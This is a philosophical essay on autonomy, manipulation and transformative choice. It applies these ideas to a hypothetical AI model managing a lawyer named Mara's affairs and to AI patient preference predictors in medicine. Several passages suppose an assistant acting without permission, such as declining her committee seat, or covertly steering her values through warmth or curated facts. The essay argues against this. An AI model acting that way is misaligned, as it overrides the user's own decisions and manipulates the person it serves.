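Arranging someone's affairs behind her back plainly violates her sovereignty, even when her deepest commitments favour the result. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) imagines that he is deeply committed to a diet and is about to give in to a fancy dessert when his son takes the plate away. The son brings Enoch's life closer to Enoch's own values, but he also makes a decision that was Enoch's to make. An assistant that turned down Mara's committee seat without her permission would be worse, because it would also be acting against her present values.

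It is harder to say what is wrong with steering. Suppose that Enoch keeps kosher, is sometimes weak-willed around bacon, and eats in a cafeteria whose owner puts the bacon below eye level to help him. He can still reach down and take it, so he keeps his sovereignty, and he also stays true to his commitments. Yet something seems to be missing, which Enoch explains by comparison with archery. A skilled archer may hit the bullseye, but if a gust of wind carried the arrow there, the shot falls short of the full achievement. Full autonomy likewise requires that a person live by her commitments *because* she had the say. If Enoch resists the bacon unaided, "it was his choice, and he keeps kosher" is a good explanation of his lunch, but in the cafeteria a good explanation also has to mention the owner.

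To the objection that every choice has outside causes, even the temperature of the room, Enoch replies that the loss of autonomy comes in degrees and depends on which causes matter to a good explanation of the choice. An owner who put the bacon there for no particular reason would usually take away little or no autonomy. Enoch also doesn't think that every nudge is wrong, only that some relationships include a duty not to influence the other person in this way. An assistant that manages someone's calendar, money and correspondence plausibly has such a duty. Its case also differs from the cafeteria owner's because he nudges people towards values they already hold.

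Telling someone the verdict can be harmless. If a friend mentions that a dish contains bacon and Enoch leaves it, the friend has given him a fact to reason with and has not reduced his autonomy. By contrast, an employer who explains the merits of a pension plan in a deep voice, because people trust deep voices, is partly persuading and partly nudging. A forecast about Mara is more like the deep voice if she can't inspect the grounds for it and believes it simply because the assistant is usually right.

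Some philosophers would accept little of this. Mikhail Valdman, on Enoch's reading, denies that anything like sovereignty has value. If he is right, a person loses nothing of worth when someone else runs her life well by her own standards. Enoch agrees that people can hand over some decisions without loss. He would happily let an expert choose his retirement plan, because he only wants the right answer, and delegating can itself be an exercise of autonomy. Choosing a romantic partner is different, since it also matters who chooses. A career probably lies between the two. But a decision is delegated only if the person hands it over, and even Valdman's view wouldn't justify an assistant in acting on values its user doesn't hold.

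The remaining option is to alter the person directly. After the implant changes her, she has new deep commitments, lives by them and makes her own decisions. Judged only by her state afterwards, her sovereignty and non-alienation both seem intact.

### Ann and Beth

Whether anything is still wrong afterwards depends on whether the origins of a person's motives matter to her autonomy. On Frankfurt's account, a person acts freely if she acts on a desire that she also wants to be moved by, no matter how she came to have either desire. The philosopher Taylor Cyr calls such accounts structuralist, because on them freedom depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together at the time of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), by contrast, defines autonomous people as those who live by motives that are their own and not the product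 of manipulation.

Alfred Mele, who defends a historical view, made the best-known case against structuralism. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department, but Ann works tirelessly at her teaching and research, while Beth prefers other pursuits and does only as much work as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has a team of psychologists and neuroscientists find out what drives Ann. Without telling Beth, the team gives her Ann's values and removes any that compete with them. Beth then thinks about her life, finds that she wants to devote it to philosophy, and wholeheartedly approves of this desire.

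The case supports an argument about shortcuts:

1. Ann and the new Beth have the same values, and both endorse them on reflection.
2. Ann is autonomous with respect to those values, and Beth isn't.
3. If autonomy depended only on a person's present attitudes, Ann and Beth would be equally autonomous.
4. So autonomy also depends on how a person's values arose.
5. How good a set of values is depends on what the values are, and Ann's and Beth's are the same.
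6. So giving someone good values, or better ones than she had, doesn't make up for a process that bypassed her.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that Beth isn't autonomous. Many manipulation stories make this kind of claim easy to accept because the victim ends up with terrible values. In another of Mele's stories, a kind woman called Sally wakes up with a murderer's values and kills a neighbour. Readers who excuse her may be responding to the horror of what happened. Beth's case is a better test of the question here because diligence is arguably an improvement, but for the same reason fewer people will feel strongly that she has lost anything.

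Frankfurt himself denied that she has. He held that if a person identifies with what moves her, it doesn't matter what caused her to identify with it. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021) suggests that philosophers who side with him may have a different conception of moral responsibility, which would explain why they don't share Mele's intuitions. A person can also be morally responsible for what she does even if her autonomy was violated. Beth's students may fairly praise her for her careful marking even though she has a serious grievance against the dean.

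Others accept that manipulated people are unfree but explain it without appealing to their history as Mele does. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, those who think free will is incompatible with determinism blame the victim's lack of ultimate control, while many of their opponents blame damage to the victim's mental capacities. Neither explanation separates Beth from Ann very well. If determinism is true, Ann lacks ultimate control too, and Beth, as described, reasons as well as she ever did. But Beth lost the chance to judge her new values by her earlier standards.

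If a fever had changed Beth's values instead of the dean's team, she would still have lost her old projects without any say, but nobody would have wronged her. This suggests that the process affects how autonomous she is, and that the dean's part in it gives her someone to blame. An AI system that installed the values, or the company that ran it, would be in the dean's position.

A structuralist can also condemn what the dean did, because he overrode the old Beth's commitments and her say over her own mind. Someone could therefore reject step 2 and still oppose this kind of shortcut. The disagreement matters more for deciding what to do next. Secretly restoring Beth's old values would wrong her just as the dean did if the new Beth is fully autonomous, but the case for restoring them is stronger if she isn't. On either view, the decent course is probably to tell her what happened and let her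 choose, although she would be choosing with Ann's values.

The conclusion in step 6 is also limited to the claim that good values don't stop the process from violating autonomy. It leaves open whether they could outweigh the violation. If the team had instead removed a murderer's urge to kill, they would still have damaged his autonomy, but that might have been worth it.

### Upbringing, conversion and the regress of histories

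Nobody chooses the values they grow up with. Parents reward sharing long before a child can weigh the reasons for it. If people had to reflect on values before those values could be their own, hardly anyone would be autonomous. Historical theories therefore need a way to distinguish Beth's history from an ordinary childhood.

Mele's answer relies on the idea of bypassing. The dean's team bypassed capacities that Beth already had for shaping her own mind, and left her with values she couldn't simply shed. A toddler has few such capacities to bypass, and a decent upbringing helps to build them. This account need not excuse a cult that starts on its children before they have those capacities, because such a cult also stops them from becoming able to question what it taught them. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, starts instead with ordinary indoctrination. He explains what is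 wrong with it through a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy, then applies the explanation to the more fanciful cases.

Sudden conversions are hard cases because they can feel like Beth's change from the inside. A lawyer may watch a colleague humiliate a trainee one afternoon and never want to practise again. The speed alone doesn't seem to make this change less hers, since she was responding to something she saw that mattered to her. John Christman's historical theory is based on the person's own view of the process. In his early version, a desire is autonomous only if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The lawyer probably meets this condition, but Beth doesn't, because the old Beth would have fought the dean's team. In Christman's later version, the test is whether a person who reflected on how she came by a value would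 feel alienated from it. This version allows for people who come to accept a change they first resisted, but it makes Beth harder to classify, because Ann's values might well lead her to thank the dean. Christman also requires the reflection to be free of distortion, but the only thing interfering with Beth's reasoning is that it starts from the values in question.

Mele's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the changed person's opinion. But a change may fail the test even if everyone involved, before and after, would have welcomed it. Consent given in advance seems to remove most of the objection to such a change. If Beth had asked the team for Ann's values, she would have used her capacities to direct the change, even though the change bypassed them. This is close to Ammann's criterion of self-determination, and it would also explain why Mara could choose a drug that her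 assistant may not slip into her coffee.

Saying that a value is autonomous only if it grew out of earlier autonomous values also risks a regress, because the chain leads back to infancy, when a person has no autonomous values to start from. Mele discusses this problem alongside that of "instant agents", imaginary beings who come into existence as adults with no past. Such a being can't be autonomous if autonomy requires a history of the right kind, but it could be autonomous from its first moment if autonomy requires only that no one bypassed its capacities. On the second view, a child could begin with small choices made with small capacities. A girl could autonomously decide to give a toy back to her brother without having chosen to care about him. Treating autonomy as a matter of degree also helps. Enoch describes the ideal as being part-author of one's life, and stresses that it doesn't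 require creating oneself from nothing.

Structural theories also face a regress. If a desire is mine because I want to have it, something must make that further want mine too. The philosopher Gary Watson pressed this objection, and Frankfurt responded by adding a decisive commitment that ends the series. Enoch doubts that this works, though he thinks that harmony between a person's desires at different levels still shows how deep a commitment goes. He doesn't treat harmony as the whole of autonomy, since he argues elsewhere that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous. Because both structural and historical theories face a regress, it is a poor reason to prefer Frankfurt's view to a historical one. The case of Beth is a fairly good reason to prefer some historical condition, if only a ban on bypassing.

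### Drugs, brain stimulation and persuasion

One could equate bypassing with intervening in the brain, and the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel draw a similar distinction. Indirect interventions, such as arguments and advertisements, work through the mental processes of the person they address, while direct interventions, such as drugs and brain stimulation, do not. As Douglas and Forsberg (2021) explain, Bublitz and Merkel want the law to recognize a right to mental self-determination, which would protect people from severe interference by the state or anyone else. One of their examples is food that contains a substance to stimulate the appetite, which a customer can't argue with the way they could with a poster for a burger.

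Neil Levy opposes giving this distinction moral weight. His parity principle holds that what matters is how an intervention affects the person, and that the means are irrelevant. Bublitz and Merkel argue that people have less control over states that come from direct interventions, and that such states reflect less of who they are. Levy replies that indirect influences, which people process psychologically, can damage control and self-expression just as much, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He adds that indirect influences threaten autonomy far more often at present, so the distinction doesn't even work as a rule of thumb.

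Levy is right that whether an intervention acts directly on the brain doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Elsa's cult could have relied on isolation and shame instead of drugs, and few people object to a patient taking an antidepressant she has asked for. But treating drugs and words alike doesn't make the process irrelevant. If "how the intervention affects the person" covers only the state it leaves her in, then Beth is as well off as Ann, and the principle conflicts with Mele's case. If it also covers what happened to her powers of judgment, the principle is compatible with a ban on bypassing them, whether by surgery or by speech. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) criticizes Levy on other grounds. It rejects a stronger version of his principle, which depends on the claim that notebooks and electronic devices can literally be parts of a mind, and substantially revises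 a weaker one.

In their work on moral enhancement (interventions that aim to make someone a better moral agent), Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer distinguish instead between active and passive interventions. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer* summarizes their view that the direct/indirect distinction matters only as a rough guide to how much the person takes part. Cognitive behavioural therapy is active because it works only if the patient puts in effort over time, while deep brain stimulation is passive because it requires very little of her. Focquaert and Schermer worry that passive interventions are more likely to cause large or concealed changes of identity. A concealed change is one that the person either doesn't notice or accepts without thinking, much as Beth does. The symposium also cites research by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, in which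 disruption of moral capacities was the strongest single predictor that others would see someone as no longer the same person.

Commentators found exceptions on both sides of the active/passive distinction. Bublitz pointed out that a patient can reflect on the effects of a drug as well as those of therapy. Simon Gaus noted that people who go through moral education, however active they are, are often too unaware of its influence to reflect on it. Elizabeth Shaw proposed asking directly whether the person had a chance to reflect rationally on the intervention, which the distinction seems to have been an indirect way of asking. Schermer still had a practical reason to keep the distinction, because passive interventions are easier to force on people. She and Focquaert would require informed consent for any direct intervention of this kind.

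People seem to care somewhat about how values are changed. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, asked 293 Americans about a 13-year-old bully who is offered a programme to increase empathy, using a pill in some versions and a video game in others. The pill troubled respondents significantly more. They may have been thinking of side effects, or of a child's developing brain, so the result is only weak evidence that the means matter in themselves.

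Thomas Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026) offers the most useful standard for an assistant that works mainly through words. Douglas argues for a right against mental interference, by analogy with the right against bodily interference. It protects people from some influences that change their minds through processes that don't respond to the reasons for and against the change. Altering someone's brain without consent is the clearest violation, but Douglas also includes subliminal images and the conditioning in loot boxes, the randomized prizes in video games. By this standard, an assistant that used warmth to train Mara into wanting to teach could violate her right without directly altering her brain.

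An assistant could pass Douglas's test and still determine what Mara decides. Suppose it knew a thousand true and relevant facts about law and teaching, and showed her the forty that would persuade her to become a teacher, in the order that worked best. She would weigh each one properly. Mele isolates this kind of control in a story about a goddess, Diana, who creates a fertilized egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will bring about a particular event thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and nobody bypasses his judgment. If he is still unfree, a ban on bypassing people's judgment isn't enough to protect their freedom. But Ernie didn't exist when Diana made her plan, so it overrode nobody, whereas Mara already has values and a say over her life. Enoch's account of the cafeteria gives her a complaint that Ernie lacks. If she became a teacher, a good explanation would have to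 mention that the assistant had picked the forty facts to produce that result.

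## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, someone else must decide about ventilators, feeding tubes and resuscitation. In many countries that person should use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should follow the answer. Mara's assistant would need both an accurate forecast and a justification for acting on it, and medical ethicists have debated each in detail.

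*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a typical case. S, a 26-year-old woman, has a cardiac arrest that damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive stating which treatments she would want, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have chosen. Most people leave no directive, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in.

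### How well relatives predict

In medicine, a surrogate is someone who makes decisions for a patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices. Researchers described imaginary situations to people who could still answer for themselves, asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma for months with little hope of waking, and the question was whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time.

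Surrogates whom the patients had picked were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to admit they don't know what the patient would want.

Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance, which seems harsh if chance means being right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But that is too easy a test, because on many of these questions most people want the same thing. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, compared surrogates with a simple rule drawn from opinion polls. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 percent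 chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 percent of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why surrogates did better than their usual 68 percent. Still, surrogates who knew the patient were no more accurate overall than a rule that used no information about the patient as an individual.

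### From people like the patient to the patient

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, a large survey would record people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate how likely they were to want a particular treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90 percent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, he would probably refuse them too. Doctors could give this estimate to his family or, more radically, follow it instead of asking them. People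 could also delegate the decision in advance by stating whether they would rather have a relative or the predictor make it.

Earp and colleagues want a prediction based on the patient herself. Their personalized predictor (the P4) would be a large language model trained further on material by or about her, such as emails, blog posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with her doctor. Ideally she would also have answered questions about treatments, or made a series of choices involving trade-offs, while she was well. If she hadn't, friends and family could answer on her behalf. The P4 would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences were. Surrogates would keep their legal authority and could treat the output as one more piece of evidence. In S's case, the P4 might predict that she would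 want tube feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

### What the accuracy tests found

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* in April 2026. The closest test on a large sample used other methods. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data that health records would probably contain, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6 percent.

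With that figure, the models may have done only about five percentage points better than guessing that everyone wants resuscitation. In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which draws on the Swiss part of the same survey programme, 65.2 percent of respondents wanted resuscitation, so that guess would have been right about 65 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the samples weren't identical.

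The same study found that only 9.3 percent of respondents correctly judged the chance that a 70-year-old would survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and that those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. Even a model that predicted their answers perfectly would reproduce any choices based on this mistake. Its designers would have to decide whether to predict what patients would say or what they would say if they knew the odds, which is the old problem of choosing an idealization procedure.

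In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested a language model, GPT-4, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice involved trading off survival against health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5 percent accuracy. In a further experiment, its accuracy was 53 percent after five examples and 64 percent after ten, and then levelled off. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a few remarks about treatment would give a model little basis for predicting a patient's choices.

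The highest figure comes from a Singapore project. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* describes workshops in which 15 people told an AI agent what mattered to them and then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to terminal illness. They chose for themselves before seeing the agent's choice, and agreed with the agent's choice in 86.7 percent of decisions, or 65 out of 75 if everyone completed every scenario. The sample is tiny, and participants could correct the agent between rounds, which an unconscious patient can't do.

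Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by a study that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 percent accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's figure is relative to people's own consistency, whereas surrogates' accuracy is how often they are right. If people repeated their own answers 80 percent of the time, a simulation that did 85 percent as well would be right 68 percent of the time, the same figure as for surrogates in the 2006 review.

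Researchers cannot establish whether a prediction about an actual incapacitated patient was right. The patient can't confirm it at the time, and she may die because doctors acted on it. If she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers can only compare predictions with what healthy people say they would want in imaginary situations.

Even those comparisons may measure the wrong thing. In reply to a critic, Earp and colleagues accept that the P4 should identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, not just predict the decision she would have made. It should not advise against an injection that a patient would have refused only because of a morbid fear of needles. This agrees with Enoch's view of the anxious patient, but it means a predictor could identify treatments that fit patients' values and still score badly when tested against their stated choices.

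### A correct prediction is not a choice

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that giving patients the "right" treatment isn't the same as respecting their autonomy. He thinks other benefits can justify using predictors, such as honouring a patient's identity or easing the family's burden in making the decision. A discussion in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, explains why people might disagree about this. A better prediction serves autonomy if autonomy means living in line with one's own values. It doesn't if autonomy means sovereignty, because a predictor doesn't help the patient weigh her options or express a decision, though neither does a husband who decides for her.

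The best reply to the objection is that S cannot now make a choice for anyone to override. Someone else must decide about her feeding tube, and continuing to feed her is as much a decision as stopping. The only way others can still respect her autonomy is to match her treatment to the values she had. This is close to what Annoni means by honouring her identity, so his dispute with the P4's defenders is partly about terminology.

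Another objection concerns the evidence that predictors rely on. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares predictors to a puzzle about legal proof. In the puzzle, 900 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed over the fence without paying. If the organizers sue one person at random, there is a 90 percent chance that he didn't pay, but many people think a court shouldn't find against him on that basis alone. The figure describes the crowd as a whole, and he may have bought a ticket. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled by such a verdict should also worry about predicting one patient's wishes from the wishes of similar people.

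The comparison with courts is imperfect, because a court can dismiss a weak case and leave things as they were, while S's doctors have no neutral option. Evidence about the patient herself still seems better, and the P4 was designed to supply it. Earp and colleagues give the example of a model that cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like a friend's father after a stroke. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that such tools add little when there is good evidence about the individual and can't help when there isn't. This seems to overlook evidence that exists but that a family might never find, such as one sentence in thirty years of email. But a model that found it would be useful mainly as a search tool, and the family could read the email and judge it for themselves.

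Some critics also hold that respecting patients requires understanding the reasons for their wishes, which they doubt a language model can do. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a daughter reports that her father recently said he would refuse a ventilator, doctors can respect his wish even if she doesn't know why he feels that way. This reply is fair when the patient stated the preference, but weaker when a model infers one he never expressed, because the reasons may then be the only way to tell whether the inference is sound.

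Patients may also care about how others work out their wishes, and some would hate to have a machine read their old posts. Asking them beforehand would address many of these concerns and show how much they want their families involved. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still put family involvement first once they learn that relatives often don't know what they want.

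### Why Mara's case is different

Mara can say what she wants, so an assistant that consulted a forecast instead would be using a substitute for her judgment when it could ask her. Even the P4's defenders intend it for situations in which nobody has enough information from the patient, and they welcome a suggestion to have it fill in an advance directive that the person then edits. The Singapore project has gone further in involving the patient. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that shows which values lie behind each recommendation and points out tensions between them.

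The forecast would also concern values Mara doesn't hold yet, whereas medical predictors estimate values the patient already had, using past words and choices as evidence. A P4 trained on Mara's messages would have plenty of late-night complaints to learn from, but also years of messages about wanting to be a partner. To predict that she will come to prefer teaching, the assistant would probably have to rely heavily on what happened to other lawyers like her. Sharadin's worry would then apply again, and more personal data wouldn't fully resolve it, because Mara has never written anything while preferring teaching.

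*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. The paper warns that a model might predict what a patient now thinks about a future illness without predicting what she will think once she has it. Such changes make substituted judgment less reliable, but they don't make it a rule for acting on values that a competent person hasn't formed yet.

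The assistant could argue instead that teaching would be good for Mara. Medicine has a separate standard for such decisions, the patient's best interests. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues propose using AI predictors for it in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (2026). But that standard is also meant for people who can't decide for themselves.

Substituted judgment wouldn't support the shortcut even if Mara couldn't speak. If she were in a coma for a month and her firm asked whether she still wanted to be considered for partner, the assistant would have to say yes, because that is what she would have said before the coma.

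## Choices that change the person who makes them

Mara isn't in a coma, so she can decide about teaching for herself. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that the usual way of deciding fails for some choices, because the person choosing can't tell beforehand what the outcome would be worth to them. An AI system that could predict this accurately might seem to solve the problem.

### Paul's argument

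Suppose Mara chooses between law and teaching the way decision theory recommends. She lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a value, and multiplies that value by the outcome's probability. She adds up the results to get each option's expected value, then chooses the option with the higher one.

Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains why Paul thinks this procedure fails. Part of what a life is worth to someone depends on what it is like to live it, and Paul calls this part its subjective value. People estimate subjective value by imagining themselves in that life, but they can't do this when the only way to learn what an experience is like is to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates the point with Frank Jackson's story of a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she could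 learn all the physics of colour but not what it is like to see red. Paul thinks people without children are in much the same position about parenthood, so they have no subjective value to enter into the calculation. The facts they do have, such as the cost of childcare, can't make up for this, because the unknown part might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else.

An experience may also change a person's core preferences, and Paul calls it a transformative experience if it does both. Even if Mara could work out what teaching would be worth to her, she would still have to decide whether to judge that by her standards now, as a lawyer, or by those she would have as a teacher.

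Whether teaching would be transformative for Mara depends on what she has already done. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected to Paul that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Paul replied that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. By the same reasoning, Mara's three years of training new associates may have taught her part of what she would learn as a classroom teacher.

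Paul's own solution is to choose for or against discovery. If Mara becomes a teacher, it should be because she wants to find out what teaching is like and who she would become, and if she stays in law, it should be because she would rather not. Few philosophers accept this. If the value of discovery comes from the experience itself, Mara can't know it in advance. If it comes from something else, the unknown part of the experience could outweigh it, just as it could outweigh a salary. The proposal also doesn't help her choose between two transformative options, and becoming a partner might change her as much as teaching would.

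*Choosing to be changed* suggests basing such choices on what a person already cares about. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her, but she knows she is committed to helping people in need. That gives her a reason to go whatever the experience is like. Paul accepts that such reasons exist, so the dispute is about how much weight to give them. They seem to deserve a lot, especially when a choice affects other people. Someone who had a child purely out of curiosity would be failing to consider the child. But for Mara, who has spent years working towards the partnership, this approach somewhat favours law.

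### What an accurate forecast would supply

Other critics think people can learn the value of an experience without being able to imagine it. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa describe a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't say what it was like. It would still be rational to look. Parents and former lawyers can give the same kind of testimony.

It is hard to know whose testimony applies. Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume that she has a 50 percent chance of calling it miraculous. An AI system could help by comparing Mara with far more people, and in far more respects, than her friends could.

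Suppose the assistant does this perfectly and knows how satisfied Mara would be as a teacher. According to Villiger, Paul's view is that a choice based on that knowledge alone would generally not be authentic, because Mara would not have assessed the life from her own point of view. But Paul allows an exception, which she calls reflective replacement. If scientists can predict very accurately how good or bad an outcome would be, a person may rely on their prediction, as when someone refuses heroin without having tried it.

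If science can stand in for imagination in the case of heroin, as this exception allows, a sufficiently accurate forecast could presumably do the same for teaching. Mara still wouldn't know firsthand what the life is like, so she couldn't yet appreciate what the teacher would be glad about. That is a real loss, but people often act sensibly on a trusted recommendation without such knowledge. However, the exception is for a person who uses the science to make her own choice. It supports showing Mara the forecast and its grounds if she wants them, but it doesn't permit the assistant to act on the forecast for her.

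The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo in which people read about choosing between two possible partners, one who was the better match according to a method they were told to regard as accurate and one who felt right. Participants strongly favoured the one who felt right, and they saw the choice as a matter of authenticity. Their answers suggest that accuracy alone wouldn't persuade many people to hand over such a choice, though they don't show that intuition chooses better.

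A forecast also cannot settle whether the standard of the earlier or the later self counts. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and expects that he may lose his ideals once he is rich. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as no longer existing. Even an accurate prediction that the rich man will be content would not sway him, because he does not regard a man without those ideals as himself.

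### Past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew has the most developed answer to whose standard counts. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them, much as a government decides for citizens who disagree. The present self must normally give some weight to the values of future selves, who will live with the decision, and to those of past selves who made sacrifices for it, but otherwise it has a lot of freedom.

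Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes this numerically. A self's local utilities express how much that self values each possible life. A person's global utilities, which should guide her decisions, are weighted averages of the local ones. The following example applies this to Mara, using invented numbers.

| Who is judging | Value of the life in law | Value of the life in teaching |
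|---|---|---|
| Mara at 34 | 12 | 8 |
| Mara after becoming a partner | 14 | 6 |
| Mara after becoming a teacher | 4 | 16 |

Let w be the weight that Mara at 34 gives to her later self, and 1 − w the weight she gives to her present self. If she chooses law, her later self is the partner, and the global utility of that life is 12(1 − w) + 14w, or 12 + 2w. The global utility of the life in teaching is 8(1 − w) + 16w, or 8 + 8w. Teaching has the higher global utility only if w is more than two thirds, which means that Mara gives her later self more than twice the weight of her present self.

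Pettigrew's own example gives a very different result. He imagines that he slightly prefers to remain child-free, by 12 to 8, but that if he adopted he would value being a parent at 128. Even if he gives his present self three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 38 and remaining child-free scores 12. Any weight above one thirtieth for his future self as a parent would be enough to favour adopting. He concludes that a government could legitimately nudge him towards adopting if his global utilities favoured it both before and after.

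This comes close to justifying steering Mara, but it has two weak points. First, the weights are partly up to her, so even an assistant that knew every number in the table would have to ask her to learn w. Second, the answer depends on comparing how strongly very different selves feel. If the teacher's satisfaction counted as 32 instead of 16, the weight needed would fall from two thirds to two elevenths. Paul doubts that anyone can make such comparisons reliably. She also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the problem was how to choose a future as one's own.

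### Content either way

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose a simpler test for nudges: a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares a good nudge to a satnav, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen. A text message that reminds a heart patient to take his pills easily passes the test, because he already wants to take them.

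The test gives less guidance when the nudge shapes the preference. Sunstein imagines a woman whose employer enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If her employer had enrolled her in an expensive, comprehensive plan instead, she would have liked that one just as much. Either plan leaves her better off as judged by herself, so the test doesn't settle which one her employer should have chosen.

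Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that life-changing choices can have the same structure. The table shows how this could happen to Mara. If the assistant steers her into teaching, she will judge teaching better by 16 to 4 and be grateful. If it helps her become a partner, she will judge law better by 14 to 6 and be grateful too. The original forecast, that she would come to prefer teaching, did not cover how she would feel if the firm promoted her first. An assistant that considered only the outcome it favoured could cite her future approval to justify almost anything it did.

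Asking Mara both before and after would seem to help, since at 34 she would say no to teaching. But Pettigrew shows that even two approvals can mislead. He imagines someone who values parenthood at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. If this person adopts, those values will fall to 12 and 8. He would approve of adopting at both times, although it would leave him with a life he hardly values.

Paul and Sunstein suggest that looking directly at welfare might break the tie, although they admit the two lives may be hard to compare. Looking at welfare can still rule out an option. If Mara would, by her own later judgment, be miserable as a partner, the assistant should warn her. When both lives would suit her, a small difference in predicted satisfaction is a poor reason for the assistant to choose between them.

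Ruth Chang's *Transformative Choices* offers a reason why the choice should then be Mara's. It distinguishes choices that change a person through some later event from choices that change her through the act of choosing. Chang thinks that when a person's other reasons don't settle a matter, she can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself more reason to pursue it. Critics doubt that anyone can create reasons by an act of will. If Chang is right, what Mara should choose depends partly on her own commitment. This would also follow from Carlsmith's view that people partly create their values.

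### A right to find out for oneself

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when it is permissible to try to stop someone else from making a transformative choice. One of his examples is similar to Mara's case. Siavash has a well-paid job in the city and is thinking of becoming a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen wonders whether to stop him. Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force, coercion and manipulation.

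Akhlaghi rejects three answers. Shireen might be allowed to interfere exactly when teaching would change Siavash for the worse, when stopping him would be in his best interests, or when teaching would fail to maximize his expected utility. Each answer requires knowledge that nobody has before the choice. The last two also leave open whether the present or the future Siavash matters, and Akhlaghi thinks favouring either would be arbitrary.

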